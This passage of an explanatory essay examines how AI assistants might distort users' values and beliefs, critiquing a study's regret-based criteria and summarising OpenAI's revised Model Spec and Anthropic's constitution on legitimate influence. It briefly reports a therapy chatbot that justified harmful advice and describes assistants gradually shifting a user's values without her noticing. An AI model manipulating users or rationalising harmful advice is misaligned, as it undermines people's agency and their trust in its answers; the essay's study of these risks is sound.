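These criteria draw on all the philosophers' tests. Regret is evidence that the person doesn't endorse the value, the link to the AI concerns the value's history, and pushback is evidence about the process. The criteria are cautious, which makes sense for researchers who don't want to call every change of mind a harm. But people's wording is weak evidence, because they also say "You convinced me" after hearing a good argument, and they can say "I've decided" without having noticed an influence.

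Regret can also be misleading. Suppose a man gives up a prejudice after talking to an AI, then goes back to friends who share it and resents having let a chatbot talk him into tolerance. These criteria would wrongly count his tolerance as a distortion.

The larger gap is people who never regret the change, and the study's results on false beliefs suggest there could be many of them. The model could mark a belief as distorted if it was false or unfounded, whether or not the user regretted it. It found such cases in 0.048% of conversations, and most of those users kept the belief. It had no comparable test for whether a value was wrong for someone, so it relied on the person's objections. If people notice distorted values as rarely as distorted beliefs, the model would miss most cases.

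No conversation in the main sample met the criteria for values, but some conversations that users had rated did. These got a much lower share of thumbs up than average, as we would expect, since a conversation can qualify only if the user objects. Following users for longer would catch some who come to regret a change after months or years, but not anyone like Beth.

### The rules developers give their assistants

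Developers can't wait for a settled test, because their assistants already influence people. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. One of the five underlying values in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is human agency, which in practice means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

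In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's main passage on influence. OpenAI doesn't want a model that only follows instructions literally, but it also warns against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, it can point out that they may regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

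This resembles the endorsement test, except that the person has to do the endorsing. An assistant would break the rule if it simulated Ana's reflection, as Ku's method does, and then acted on the result without asking her.

Other parts of the Spec concern process. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of the model helping someone compare job offers. The model can use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model also shouldn't use what it knows about users to slant its answers without telling them. A user who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. Ana's assistant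 therefore shouldn't guess that she wants to hear the case for working and leave out the rest without telling her.

When a user's instructions conflict over time, the model should usually follow the later one. If someone has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a lava cake, it should check with them and place the order if they confirm. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. The rule protects Ana's right to change her mind, but it has the same weakness as the endorsement test, because if an assistant has changed her values, she would use the changed values to decide whether to confirm.

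Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies a process test to influence. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It also tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This disclosure check is close to Christman's history test, except that the influencer applies it in advance.

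An AI may be a poor judge of its own influence. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained was good at justifying its harmful advice, so it might have readily disclosed what it was doing. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society.

Companies' models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Even a model that followed them perfectly might not protect Ana, because most of these rules apply to one answer or one task at a time. An assistant could give her both sides every week, mention the reasons for working first, and still move her from 30% to 50% over a year. To detect such a shift, its developer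 would have to record what she cared about at the start and show her the record a year later.
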